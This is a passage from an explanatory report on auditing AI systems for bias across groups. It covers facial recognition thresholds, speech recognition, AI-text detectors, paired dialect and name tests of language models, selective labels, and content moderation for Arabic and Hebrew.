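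Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police and the Home Office have refused to say which threshold they use. The Home Office does say in its summary that the algorithm returns the true match in over 99% of searches at the police's setting. In the laboratory's figures, that holds only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the gaps are large, which suggests that police use a threshold in that range. The Home Office describes the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", which seems too mild if those circumstances include the normal setting.

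Wilding and Boffey also report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. They reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Police described this in documents as a significant loss of effectiveness, but the figures don't separate correct candidates from wrong ones. On the laboratory's good photographs, even a threshold of 0.90 keeps 92% of true matches, so many of the lost candidates may have been wrong. True matches probably score lower on blurred camera footage, in which case the higher threshold would lose more of them.

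A search puts at risk people in the database who may resemble the unknown suspect, so it also matters whose faces the police search for. The laboratory calculated who would appear as the top wrong candidate at a threshold of 0.70. If police searched for all six groups equally often, Black women would make up 37% of these candidates and White men 4%. If police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests, the shares would be 9% and 29%. The laboratory concludes that the choice of search photographs can matter more than bias in the algorithm. That is true of the totals, but Black women account for only about 1% of the arrests in this calculation, and White men for 69%, so the burden on Black women is still far out of proportion to their share of arrests.

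The government has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that the new algorithm made no mistakes on the same photographs at score thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981. Outside that range, error rates differed between groups. At a looser threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those over 41. At a much stricter threshold, the algorithm missed 7.5% of Black volunteers and 2.6% of Asian volunteers.

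This is a large improvement, but a perfect score means the test was too easy to reveal any differences that remain at those settings. By the rule of three, finding no false positives among 60 Black women is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 5% for that group.

### Speech

A transcript can be partly right, so researchers measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They line up the system's transcript with a human one and count the words that the system replaced, left out or added:

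word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the human transcript

Suppose someone says "he said that she had already left" and the system writes "he said she had all ready left". It has left out "that", replaced "already" with "all" and added "ready". Three errors in seven words give a word error rate of 43%, though any reader would understand the sentence. Dropping the word "not" from a 100-word witness statement can reverse its meaning, but gives a rate of 1%. Word error rate is good for comparing groups, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the errors do.

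The human transcript is also less neutral than the identity of a face. If a speaker says "gonna" and the transcriber writes "going to", a system that writes "gonna" gets marked wrong. This is more likely to affect speakers of dialects with no settled spelling, so an auditor needs to apply the same transcription rules to the human transcript and the system's output before counting errors.

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, using recordings matched by length and by the speakers' age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The systems got at least half the words wrong in nearly a quarter of the Black speakers' recordings, compared with under 2% of the white speakers' recordings.

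The relative gap was just as large on identical short phrases that Black and white speakers both happened to say. This suggests that the systems had more trouble with pronunciation than with grammar or vocabulary. But the Black speakers came from the eastern United States and the white speakers from California, so some of the gap may reflect regional differences.

More recent models have a similar weakness. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested four models that had learned mostly from recordings without transcripts. The models made more errors on African American English than on mainstream American English, even though this kind of training might be expected to help with dialects for which transcripts are scarce. The more features of the dialect an utterance contained, the more errors they made.

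Differences between whole languages are even larger, and the amount of training data explains much of them. In 2022, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the speech recognition model Whisper and estimated that a language's word error rate halves with every sixteenfold increase in its training data. On that estimate, a language with 1/256 as much data as another would have about four times the error rate.

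Companies have since extended coverage to many more languages. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a set of models for more than 1,600 languages, many of which no speech recognition system had covered before. Meta reported a character error rate below 10% for 78% of them, which leaves around 350 languages at 10% or higher. This measure counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, which suits languages that have very long words or are written without spaces, but it produces lower numbers than counting wrong words. If one letter in ten is wrong and the mistakes fall at random, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one. Real mistakes cluster, so the true share is usually lower, but a transcript with a 10% character error rate can still need heavy correction.

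An average for a whole language also doesn't show how a system handles accents within it. The system may do well on a newsreader's Bengali but badly on the Bengali spoken in a border district.

### Writing

AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a document. Teachers and journals use them to look for cheating, so a false positive can lead to a false accusation.

Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of these essays as AI-generated. The detectors were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders (about 13 years old).

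The likely reason is that many detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Language models tend to write predictable text, and so do people with a limited vocabulary. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, reports that the essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. False positives fell sharply when the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with more native-sounding words, and rose when they had it simplify the American essays.

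The comparison was weakened by differences between the two sets of essays in topic, purpose and the writers' ages, as well as first language. The rewriting experiment helps with this because it changed the wording and kept the topic, but an essay that ChatGPT has revised is no longer purely human writing.

A much larger test avoids both problems. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers, both before and after a native-speaking editor at an editing company revised them. The company banned its editors from using AI to rewrite text. The table shows, for six of the detectors, the share of documents from 2018 to 2022 that each wrongly flagged.

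| Detector | Original | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These results partly confirm the earlier study. Several detectors wrongly flag non-native academics' writing at rates that no university could accept. But four of the 13 flagged fewer than 1% of the original documents, so high false positive rates are a fault of particular detectors and their settings. Native editing reduced the flags for MAGE but increased them for Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, which suggests that non-native style isn't what triggers detectors in general.

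The study included no native writers, so it measures how often detectors are wrong about non-native writers but not whether they are wrong about them more often than about others. A detector that flags everything, as Log-rank did, is useless but has no gap between groups. The researchers used each detector as supplied, and a different threshold might have made some of the worst ones usable. They tested no commercial products. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents.

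Jiang and colleagues (2024) reported more reassuring results in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*. They trained their own detectors on essays from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, and found near-perfect accuracy and no bias against non-native writers. However, their detectors were trained on the same kind of essay they were tested on, including essays by non-native writers, an advantage that a general-purpose detector in a classroom does not have.

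Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, responded to the 2023 study, although it was not among the companies studied. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, which is below its recommended minimum. If that is right, schools can avoid the gap by checking only texts that meet the minimum. The same paper describes anecdotal evidence that detectors also mistake autistic people's writing for AI output. It adds that a plagiarism checker can show the copied source, whereas a detector gives only a verdict and a score. This leaves a wrongly accused student with nothing specific to rebut.

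### From the test to real use

Error rates from a test apply only to cases that resemble the test set. The National Physical Laboratory's photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Police searches use stills from security cameras, doorbells and phones. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some users had submitted pictures that were blurred or contained several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article. If poor photographs lower the scores of true matches, the range in which the Idemia algorithm made no mistakes may be narrower in practice, or may not exist.

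The police database also has about 100 times as many photographs as the laboratory's, which gives every search many more chances of a false match. The real false positive rates at any given threshold are therefore probably higher than those in the table.

The laboratory also tested only the algorithm, not the officers who check its results, so the test could not measure how many false positives the officers catch. The Home Office argues that this checking protects the public, because two people review each match and police must find other evidence before they act. The inspectors found that some investigators did not know this rule, and that officers relied too heavily on a match in a small number of cases.

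The version an auditor tests also matters. Cognitec told Biometric Update that several upgrades since version 5.5, which the laboratory tested, had significantly reduced bias. The current version is 5.9. The upgrades may have reduced bias, but the police were still using 5.5, so for people in the police database, that was the right version to test.

Companies can improve their programs quickly once a test names them. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the *Gender Shades* test after the three companies had released new versions of their programs. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 21% to 2% at Microsoft, from 35% to 4% at Face++ and from 35% to 17% at IBM. Amazon, which the first test had not covered, had an error rate of 31% for the same group. The three companies knew what kind of test to expect, so their programs may have improved less on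 other faces than on these photographs.

A test result for one product can also be wrongly applied to another. Essex Police said they would set their live face recognition cameras to a threshold of "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that this figure came from a test of NEC's software, while Essex uses Corsight's. Each maker has its own scoring scale, so 0.6 on one is not necessarily equivalent to 0.6 on another. The National Physical Laboratory has since tested Corsight's software separately.

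## What happens when only the accent, dialect or name is changed?

Paired tests, such as the résumé studies, don't require the auditor to know the correct decision. If two applications differ only in a signal of the applicant's group, they should get the same decision. If they don't, at least one decision is wrong.

The test also identifies a cause. Housing researchers had to send two different people, matched as closely as possible, to the same landlord. An auditor can run a program twice on the same application and change only the name, so any difference in the result comes from the name.

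Language models may give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor has to run each version several times and check how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

### From pairs to an estimate

The usual estimate is the average difference within pairs. In an invented example, a program scores six interview answers from 0 to 100. The auditor submits each answer in a standard accent and in a regional one.

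| Answer | Standard accent | Regional accent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 79 | 3 |
| 2 | 64 | 62 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 86 | 5 |
| 4 | 55 | 56 | −1 |
| 5 | 73 | 69 | 4 |
| 6 | 47 | 42 | 5 |
| Average | 68.7 | 65.7 | 3.0 |

Scores are three points lower on average with the regional accent. The differences have a standard deviation of 2.28, so the standard error is 2.28/√6, or 0.93. With only six pairs, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 2.57 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points.

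Pairing makes the test far more sensitive because the quality of the answer cancels out within each pair. If 12 different people had given answers with the same scores, the auditor could only compare the two averages, and the standard error would be 9.4 points because some answers are much better than others. An unpaired test would need about 100 times as many answers to be equally precise.

With yes-or-no decisions, the evidence comes from the pairs in which the decision switches. Suppose a program screens 200 résumés, each under two names. It invites 12 people only under the first name and four only under the second, so the gap is 8 in 200, or four percentage points. If the name had no systematic effect, each of the 16 switches would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would happen about 8% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not significant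 at the 5% level.

An average can also hide differences that run in opposite directions. If an accent adds ten points to half the answers and takes ten from the rest, the average difference is zero. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) therefore also averages the size of each difference, ignoring its sign. This second measure rises above zero if any pair differs, even by chance, so an auditor should compare it with the figure from submitting the same version twice.

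### Dialect and hidden stereotypes

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, researchers in the United States phoned landlords using different dialects, and landlords offered fewer viewings to callers who sounded Black, according to the computer scientist Chowdhury Abdullah in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*. Linguists have a more controlled version, the matched guise test, in which listeners rate recordings of one speaker using different accents.

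*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to language models. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English and paired each with a translation into standard American English, such as one pair that began "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts did not mention race. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and varied the prompts because small changes in wording can shift the results.

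The models associated African American English with words such as "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". By the researchers' measure, these associations were more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded in experiments, including those from the 1930s. Yet when asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive descriptions.

Training seems to have widened this gap between overt and covert attitudes. The researchers compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the models' open descriptions of African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of the words they associated with the dialect barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An auditor who had only asked the models about race would have concluded that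 the problem was solved.

The associations also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 22.8% if it was in standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

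The experiment is good evidence that dialect can influence such decisions, but a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a real case. A model given only one tweet may rely on dialect more than it would with the full case file a court would have.

Hofmann and colleagues also used Appalachian English and texts with artificial errors to test whether the models were responding to non-standard dialects in general or to perceived mistakes. Neither explanation accounted for the results. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for something about to happen, were enough to evoke the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

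### Do newer models do better?

Kondapally and colleagues ran the same 2,019 pairs through Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a "mini" version of GPT-4. They asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness, and took the most common of five answers. When the models rated each tweet separately, they still favoured standard English on nearly every trait.

Most of these effects were small to moderate. The researchers measured them with Cohen's d, which divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. A value of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Across the three models, the values were about 0.59 to 0.69 for how articulate a tweet was and below 0.2 for determination.

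The gaps grew when the models rated both versions side by side, with DeepSeek-V3's values rising by 52% on average. Kondapally and colleagues argue that this setting is closer to real uses such as ranking job candidates. They are partly right, since ranking does compare people directly, but real candidates rarely say the same thing. When two texts have the same content, dialect is almost the only difference between them, so the increase may be smaller when candidates also differ in substance.

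The researchers also found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse in side-by-side comparisons. They present this as contrary to the earlier work, but the two findings are compatible because Hofmann and colleagues' open questions named a racial group, whereas the newer prompts named a way of speaking. Developers may have trained models to describe African Americans favourably without doing the same for African American English. When Llama and DeepSeek-V3 rated tweets one at a time, however, naming the dialect reduced the bias.

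Tests in German gave similar results. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that every model tested showed bias, both in the adjectives it chose and in its decisions. The bias was greater when the prompt labelled people as dialect speakers. The models included GPT-5 mini, according to the German broadcaster DW, and the seven dialects included Bavarian and Kölsch. The models tended to describe the speakers as uneducated or as farm workers. These stereotypes concern class and region, so a model can be prejudiced about dialect even where race is not the issue.

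### Race or prestige?

Comparing standard American English with African American English cannot separate race from prestige, because the two varieties differ in both. Abdullah and Rita Orji, of Dalhousie University in Canada, designed a test to separate them. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in the two American varieties, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The researchers tested ten models with publicly available weights, measuring how strongly each associated the writer, as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, with words such as "trustworthy" or "shady". They collected over half a million scores.

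The researchers found that the models attach different stereotypes to the different varieties. Comparing the two Nigerian varieties helps explain why a model marks a variety down, because both suggest an African writer but the standard one carries more prestige. If a model marks down Pidgin and African American English but not Nigerian Standard English, prestige is the likelier explanation. If it marks down all three, race or foreignness is more likely. The four varieties cannot separate race from foreignness, since Nigerian Standard English suggests both.

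Abdullah told Smith that ordinary testing of outputs will not catch this kind of bias, because it is in the probabilities that a model gives to words and not in the text it produces. This is true of some systems. Suppose a screening tool always gives its most likely answer, and a change of dialect lowers the probability of "reliable" from 70% to 60%. The tool still answers "reliable", so someone who sees only the answer won't notice the change. But if the probability started at 55%, the same drop would change the answer, so an auditor who submits enough borderline cases could find the bias. If the tool picks its answers at random according to their probabilities, an auditor could also detect the drop by running each version many times. Kondapally and colleagues found significant gaps in the models' final ratings.

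### Spoken accents

Tests on speech are harder to control than tests on text. If an auditor records people with different accents, the recordings also differ in pitch, speaker age and sound quality. Software can generate the same voice in several accents, but may make some of them sound unnatural.

*VIBE* (2026) uses recordings of real people to test models that take speech as input. It measures how much each model's answers shift with the speaker's accent, then repeats the test on a second collection of recordings with 24 speakers. The models that were most biased on the first collection tended to be the most biased on the second (a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be an identical order). In both collections, accent mattered most when the model gave advice and least when it reviewed job candidates. On the second, the average bias score was 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for reviewing candidates,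 so an audit of hiring alone would have missed most of the bias.

An audit's result can depend as much on the measure as on the task. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used a language model to judge the answers that three speech models gave to people with six English accents. LFM2-Audio gave Eastern European speakers less helpful answers than Southern British speakers, by 0.59 points on the study's scale, while Qwen3-Omni's largest gap was 0.14. But when the judge picked the best and worst answers from 238 groups of answers, no accent did significantly better or worse than mainstream US English. The judge also found the answers equally respectful in 88% of direct comparisons, so an audit that checked only for insults or condescension would have found little.

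*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models on spoken questions and found them fairly robust to accent and gender. In one set of results, accuracy on English questions was between 78.75% and 80.5% for American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered accuracy by up to 5.25 points. This comparison helps an auditor judge how large the accent effect is, because the order of the options clearly should not matter. But multiple-choice questions leave little room for opinions about the speaker, so the models could still be biased when they give advice or rate people.

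If changing the accent changes the result, the model may have misjudged the speaker or misrecognized the words, as speech recognition systems often do. An auditor could submit the recordings again with a correct transcript. If the result no longer changes with the accent, misrecognized words were probably the cause.

### Did only one thing change?

A paired test shows the effect of whatever the auditor changed, which may be more than the auditor intended. A name can suggest class, age, region or religion as well as ethnicity. If changing only the surname changes a program's output, any of these associations could be the reason. Using many names that vary in class within each ethnic group can help separate the effect of class from that of ethnicity. If the program marks down working-class names equally in each group, ethnicity does not explain the lower marks.

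Changing only the dialect is harder still, because an auditor has to rewrite the text. Orji told Dalhousie News that any difference in the models' responses "has to come from the dialect and nothing else", since the versions mean the same thing. This is true only to the extent that the translations are exact. In African American English, "be" can show that something happens habitually, and a translation may lose that meaning. A translator who also tidies the slang and spelling makes the text more formal, which may itself change the model's response.

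In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, to complete sentences on sensitive subjects such as religion and politics, and collected over 24,000 responses. Some users said they were Black, Singaporean or white. Others did not state an identity but wrote the instruction in African American English or Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English). The models refused more often when users said they were Black, and almost never when the instruction was in dialect. Answers to instructions in dialect were also closer to the reference text, but more negative in tone on some subjects.

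The standard English instruction plainly asked for a one-sentence response. The African American English version began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" and asked for "a quick lil'" answer. It was more casual and added an appeal for help, and either difference could have made the models more willing to answer. The researchers drafted the wording with a language model and checked it against linguistic guidelines. They describe their results as evidence about dialect cues, not about the natural speech of either community.

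Using real text avoids artificial wording but gives up some control. Hofmann and colleagues tested one set of tweets paired with translations and a second set that were not translations of each other. Speakers of different dialects often write about different subjects, and a company that screens social media posts would see those differences too. The two sets gave broadly consistent results, which makes it less likely that faulty translations produced the main finding.

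Auditors can also run these tests on products already in use. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reports that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, gave lower-quality answers to questions in minority dialects of English, and that typing errors made the problem worse. If an auditor's dialect versions contain more typos than the standard ones, some of the measured gap will come from the typos.

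### The same résumés with a different prompt

The rest of the prompt can also affect the result. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on about 110 real résumés for information technology jobs, changing only the names to suggest Black or white and male or female candidates. Every prompt included one of four instructions to avoid bias. With a simple prompt, these instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates below two percentage points for four open models.

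The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one model, Mistral Small, grew from two points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of six to nine points in the same direction. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

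The effects of other changes were just as hard to predict. The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of the model's explanations mentioned either. An auditor who reads a single explanation may find it reasonable, and can detect the bias only by comparing the model's responses to both versions of the résumé.

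The researchers also replaced the names with membership of a college alumni group. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The colleges are in the same cities and have broadly similar academic standing, but they could still signal prestige or academic focus as well as race. To test this, Karvonen and Marks located patterns in the open models' internal activity that tracked race in a separate set of examples. Neutralising these patterns, along with similar ones for gender, greatly reduced the preference. This is good evidence that race was involved, but an auditor who sees only outputs could not run the test, because it requires access to the model's internals.

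These models favoured Black candidates, whereas the dialect experiments found prejudice against speakers of African American English. The studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that names and dialect can have opposite effects even when both point to the same group. An employer who knows that a tool treats Black-sounding names well still knows little about how it would treat a cover letter with features of African American English.

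### How much a null result is worth

If a paired test finds no gap, the first thing to check is how large a gap it could have missed. Suppose an auditor changes the name on 200 résumés and no decision switches. By the rule of three, the true switching rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 15,000 people in a million. A larger test can rule out smaller gaps. With 2,000 résumés, of which 20 succeed only under the first name and 20 only under the second, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.6 to 0.6 percentage points. That rules out gaps near the size of those Karvonen and Marks found, at least for the prompt tested.

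A paired test can also miss bias when a system gives nearly everyone the same result, since a model that rejects every candidate treats both members of each pair alike. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone when told to accept only the top 10%, so Karvonen and Marks used an older version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in that experiment. An auditor can check for this problem by including pairs that should get different results, such as a qualified candidate and one who lacks the required degree. If the system treats even those alike, its equal treatment of names is very weak evidence that it is unbiased.

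A null result is most convincing when the auditor uses the operator's actual prompt, realistic cases and the same output that people act on, and when the model has not detected that it is being tested. Even then, the result covers only the signals and settings tried. A positive result is easier to interpret, because a clear and repeatable gap in one realistic setting shows that the signal affects decisions there. An operator who changes the prompt or the model should repeat the test, since a line about selectivity brought back a gap that had disappeared.

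## How are errors measured when the right answer or a person's group is unknown?

An auditor can't run a paired test on records of past decisions, because each person went through the system only once. To measure an error-rate gap in these records, the auditor needs to know each person's right answer and group, and often at least one is missing.

### What appeals reveal

A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. This is called the selective labels problem. An auditor has true answers for only some people, and earlier decisions determined which ones. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system then come from the process it is supposed to improve.

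Appeals create the same problem. In the invented election office's North district, the program flagged 780 people, and 380 of them (49%) were eligible voters. Suppose an outsider sees only the results of appeals. The table shows three ways the appeals could turn out.

| | Eligible people who appeal | Ineligible people who appeal | Successful appeals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible people appeal more often | 190 | 40 | 190 | 83% |
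| Both appeal equally often | 190 | 200 | 190 | 49% |
| Eligible people appeal more often, but most lack the required documents | 190 | 40 | 60 | 26% |

The overturn rate matches the true share of wrong flags only in the second case, where the office decides every appeal correctly and people are equally likely to appeal whether or not their flag was right. In the third case, the office records 130 eligible appellants as correctly flagged because they could not prove they were eligible.

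About 70% of US tax audits are done by post, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024). If the taxpayer doesn't reply in time, the tax authority (the IRS) generally disallows the claim. The record then looks the same whether the claim was false or the taxpayer didn't understand the letter.

Different appeal rates can also reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose two language groups each have 10,000 eligible voters, and the program wrongly flags 200 majority speakers and 400 minority speakers. The notices are only in the majority language, so 60% of the wrongly flagged majority speakers appeal, but only 15% of the wrongly flagged minority speakers do. If all these appeals succeed, the office overturns 120 flags in the majority group and 60 in the minority group. Counting only overturned flags would then suggest that the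 minority group had half as many errors, when it actually had twice as many.

Appeals can't reveal false negatives at all, because people whom the program passes have no reason to appeal.

### Filling in the missing answers

An auditor who makes no assumptions about the unchecked cases can say very little. The first row of the table shows that the office checked 230 of the 780 flags and found 190 wrong. The other 550 could all be right or all be wrong, so the share of wrong flags could be anything from 24% to 95%.

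Researchers often train a model on the cases with known outcomes and use its predictions for the rest. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) takes this approach and acknowledges that selective labels cannot determine error-rate gaps without further assumptions. The predictions are reliable only if people with the same recorded details have similar outcomes, whether or not those outcomes are known. This assumption fails if, for example, a loan officer rejected applicants for good reasons that are not in the file.

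De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for missing outcomes often fail even when the records contain everything relevant. For instance, if a bank has never lent to a certain kind of applicant, it has no outcomes for them to learn from. They propose using experts' judgement in place of the missing outcome in cases where experts consistently agree. This helps only if the experts aren't all making the same mistake.

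The most reliable remedy is to check a random sample of everyone, flagged or not. The IRS does this with research audits, which examine nearly every line of a tax return. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these audits to study how the IRS chooses whom to audit among people claiming a tax credit for low-income workers. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. Ordinary audits could not have shown this, because they reveal underreporting only on the returns the IRS chose to examine.

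Some questions can be answered by checking a small random sample, while others need a much larger one. In North, checking 200 randomly chosen flags would estimate the share that are wrong to within about seven percentage points. But only 100 of the 9,220 people whom the program passed are ineligible, so a random sample of 200 passes would include only about two of them.

### When reviewers supply the answers

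For some tasks, no later event shows what the right answer was. For example, whether a post is offensive is a matter of judgement, so auditors ask people to label posts and treat their labels as the right answers. These people may themselves be biased.

The best-known evidence comes from Sap and colleagues (2019), as summarised in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026). They found that features of African American English correlated with labels such as "toxic" in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive as other tweets. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so misreading was part of the problem. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that such prompting can also bring out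 annotators' prejudices.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found that the classifiers tended to flag African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than standard English. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist, while the annotators' own race made no difference. Recruiting annotators of several races may therefore not be enough to remove the bias.

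If reviewers and the system share a bias, an audit can miss it completely. Suppose a system wrongly flags 180 of 900 harmless posts in a dialect (20%) and 36 of 900 harmless posts in the standard language (4%). The reviewers also misread 150 of those 180 dialect posts as offensive, but judge everything else correctly. By their labels, only 750 dialect posts are harmless and the system wrongly flagged 30 of them, or 4%, so the gap of 16 percentage points disappears. Adding more reviewers who don't know the dialect would only make the result look more certain.

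### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran into these difficulties when it examined whether it moderated Arabic and Hebrew content fairly. Its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, had called for an independent examination after the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR, which published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* in September 2022.

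BSR had access to staff and internal data, so it saw far more than an output-only auditor would. It found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and more often failed to remove Hebrew posts that broke its rules. Meta had an automated classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, and had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis.

Even with this access, BSR could not calculate error rates. It had no data on how often posts in either language broke the rules, and wrote that there was no established "ground truth" for how much content Meta should have removed. Counting errors per user accounts for the difference in population, but not for differences in how much people posted or how often they broke the rules. Meta had no measure of the posts it missed, so the finding about Hebrew relies on interviews and internal documents. BSR's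 account of the direction of the bias is credible because the data, interviews and individual cases broadly agree, but the size of the bias remains unknown.

BSR also concluded that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. The classifiers were trained on human reviewers' decisions, and probably reproduced the mistakes of reviewers who lacked the language skills or cultural knowledge to judge the posts. An auditor who scored the classifiers against the same reviewers' decisions would miss those mistakes. Appeals would not have revealed all of them either, and users who did not appeal kept the penalties for wrongly removed posts.

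In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) reported that it had fully implemented 16 of the 21 recommendations. In November 2024 it introduced a system that sends Arabic posts to moderators who are likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors but gives no error rates. Citing other priorities, it also decided not to track how much hateful content targets particular groups, so neither Meta nor anyone else can tell which groups its moderation protects least.

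### Languages with few labelled examples

Researchers can write test cases themselves instead of relying on reviewers' readings of other people's posts. The HateCheck test set (2021) pairs hateful messages with harmless ones that contain the same slur or swear word. Sabadin and colleagues report that the four models in the original test correctly classified nearly all the harmless swearing, but only about 18% to 40% of the harmless messages with slurs that a group had reclaimed for itself. Native speakers have since written similar cases in ten languages.

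More recent projects cover languages with much less data. AfriHate (2025) collected hateful and abusive posts in 15 African languages, labelled by native speakers who knew the local culture, and found that models' performance depended heavily on the language. SEAHateCheck (2026), a similar project for Southeast Asian languages, found the lowest accuracy in Tagalog.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems in 11 languages. They compared how reliably each system ranked harmful messages above similar but harmless ones with how accurately an individual native speaker judged the same messages. This is a sensible standard when native speakers disagree about some cases. The systems fell short of it in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages, but results for Arabic and for Hindi written in Latin letters stayed close to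 chance. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, an online-safety company, though the study tested no commercial services.

They also found that if an auditor counts only false positives, speakers of the language a system processes worst can appear to be treated the most fairly. At the extreme, a system that cannot process a language at all and flags nothing in it has a false positive rate of zero, but leaves its speakers with no protection from abuse.

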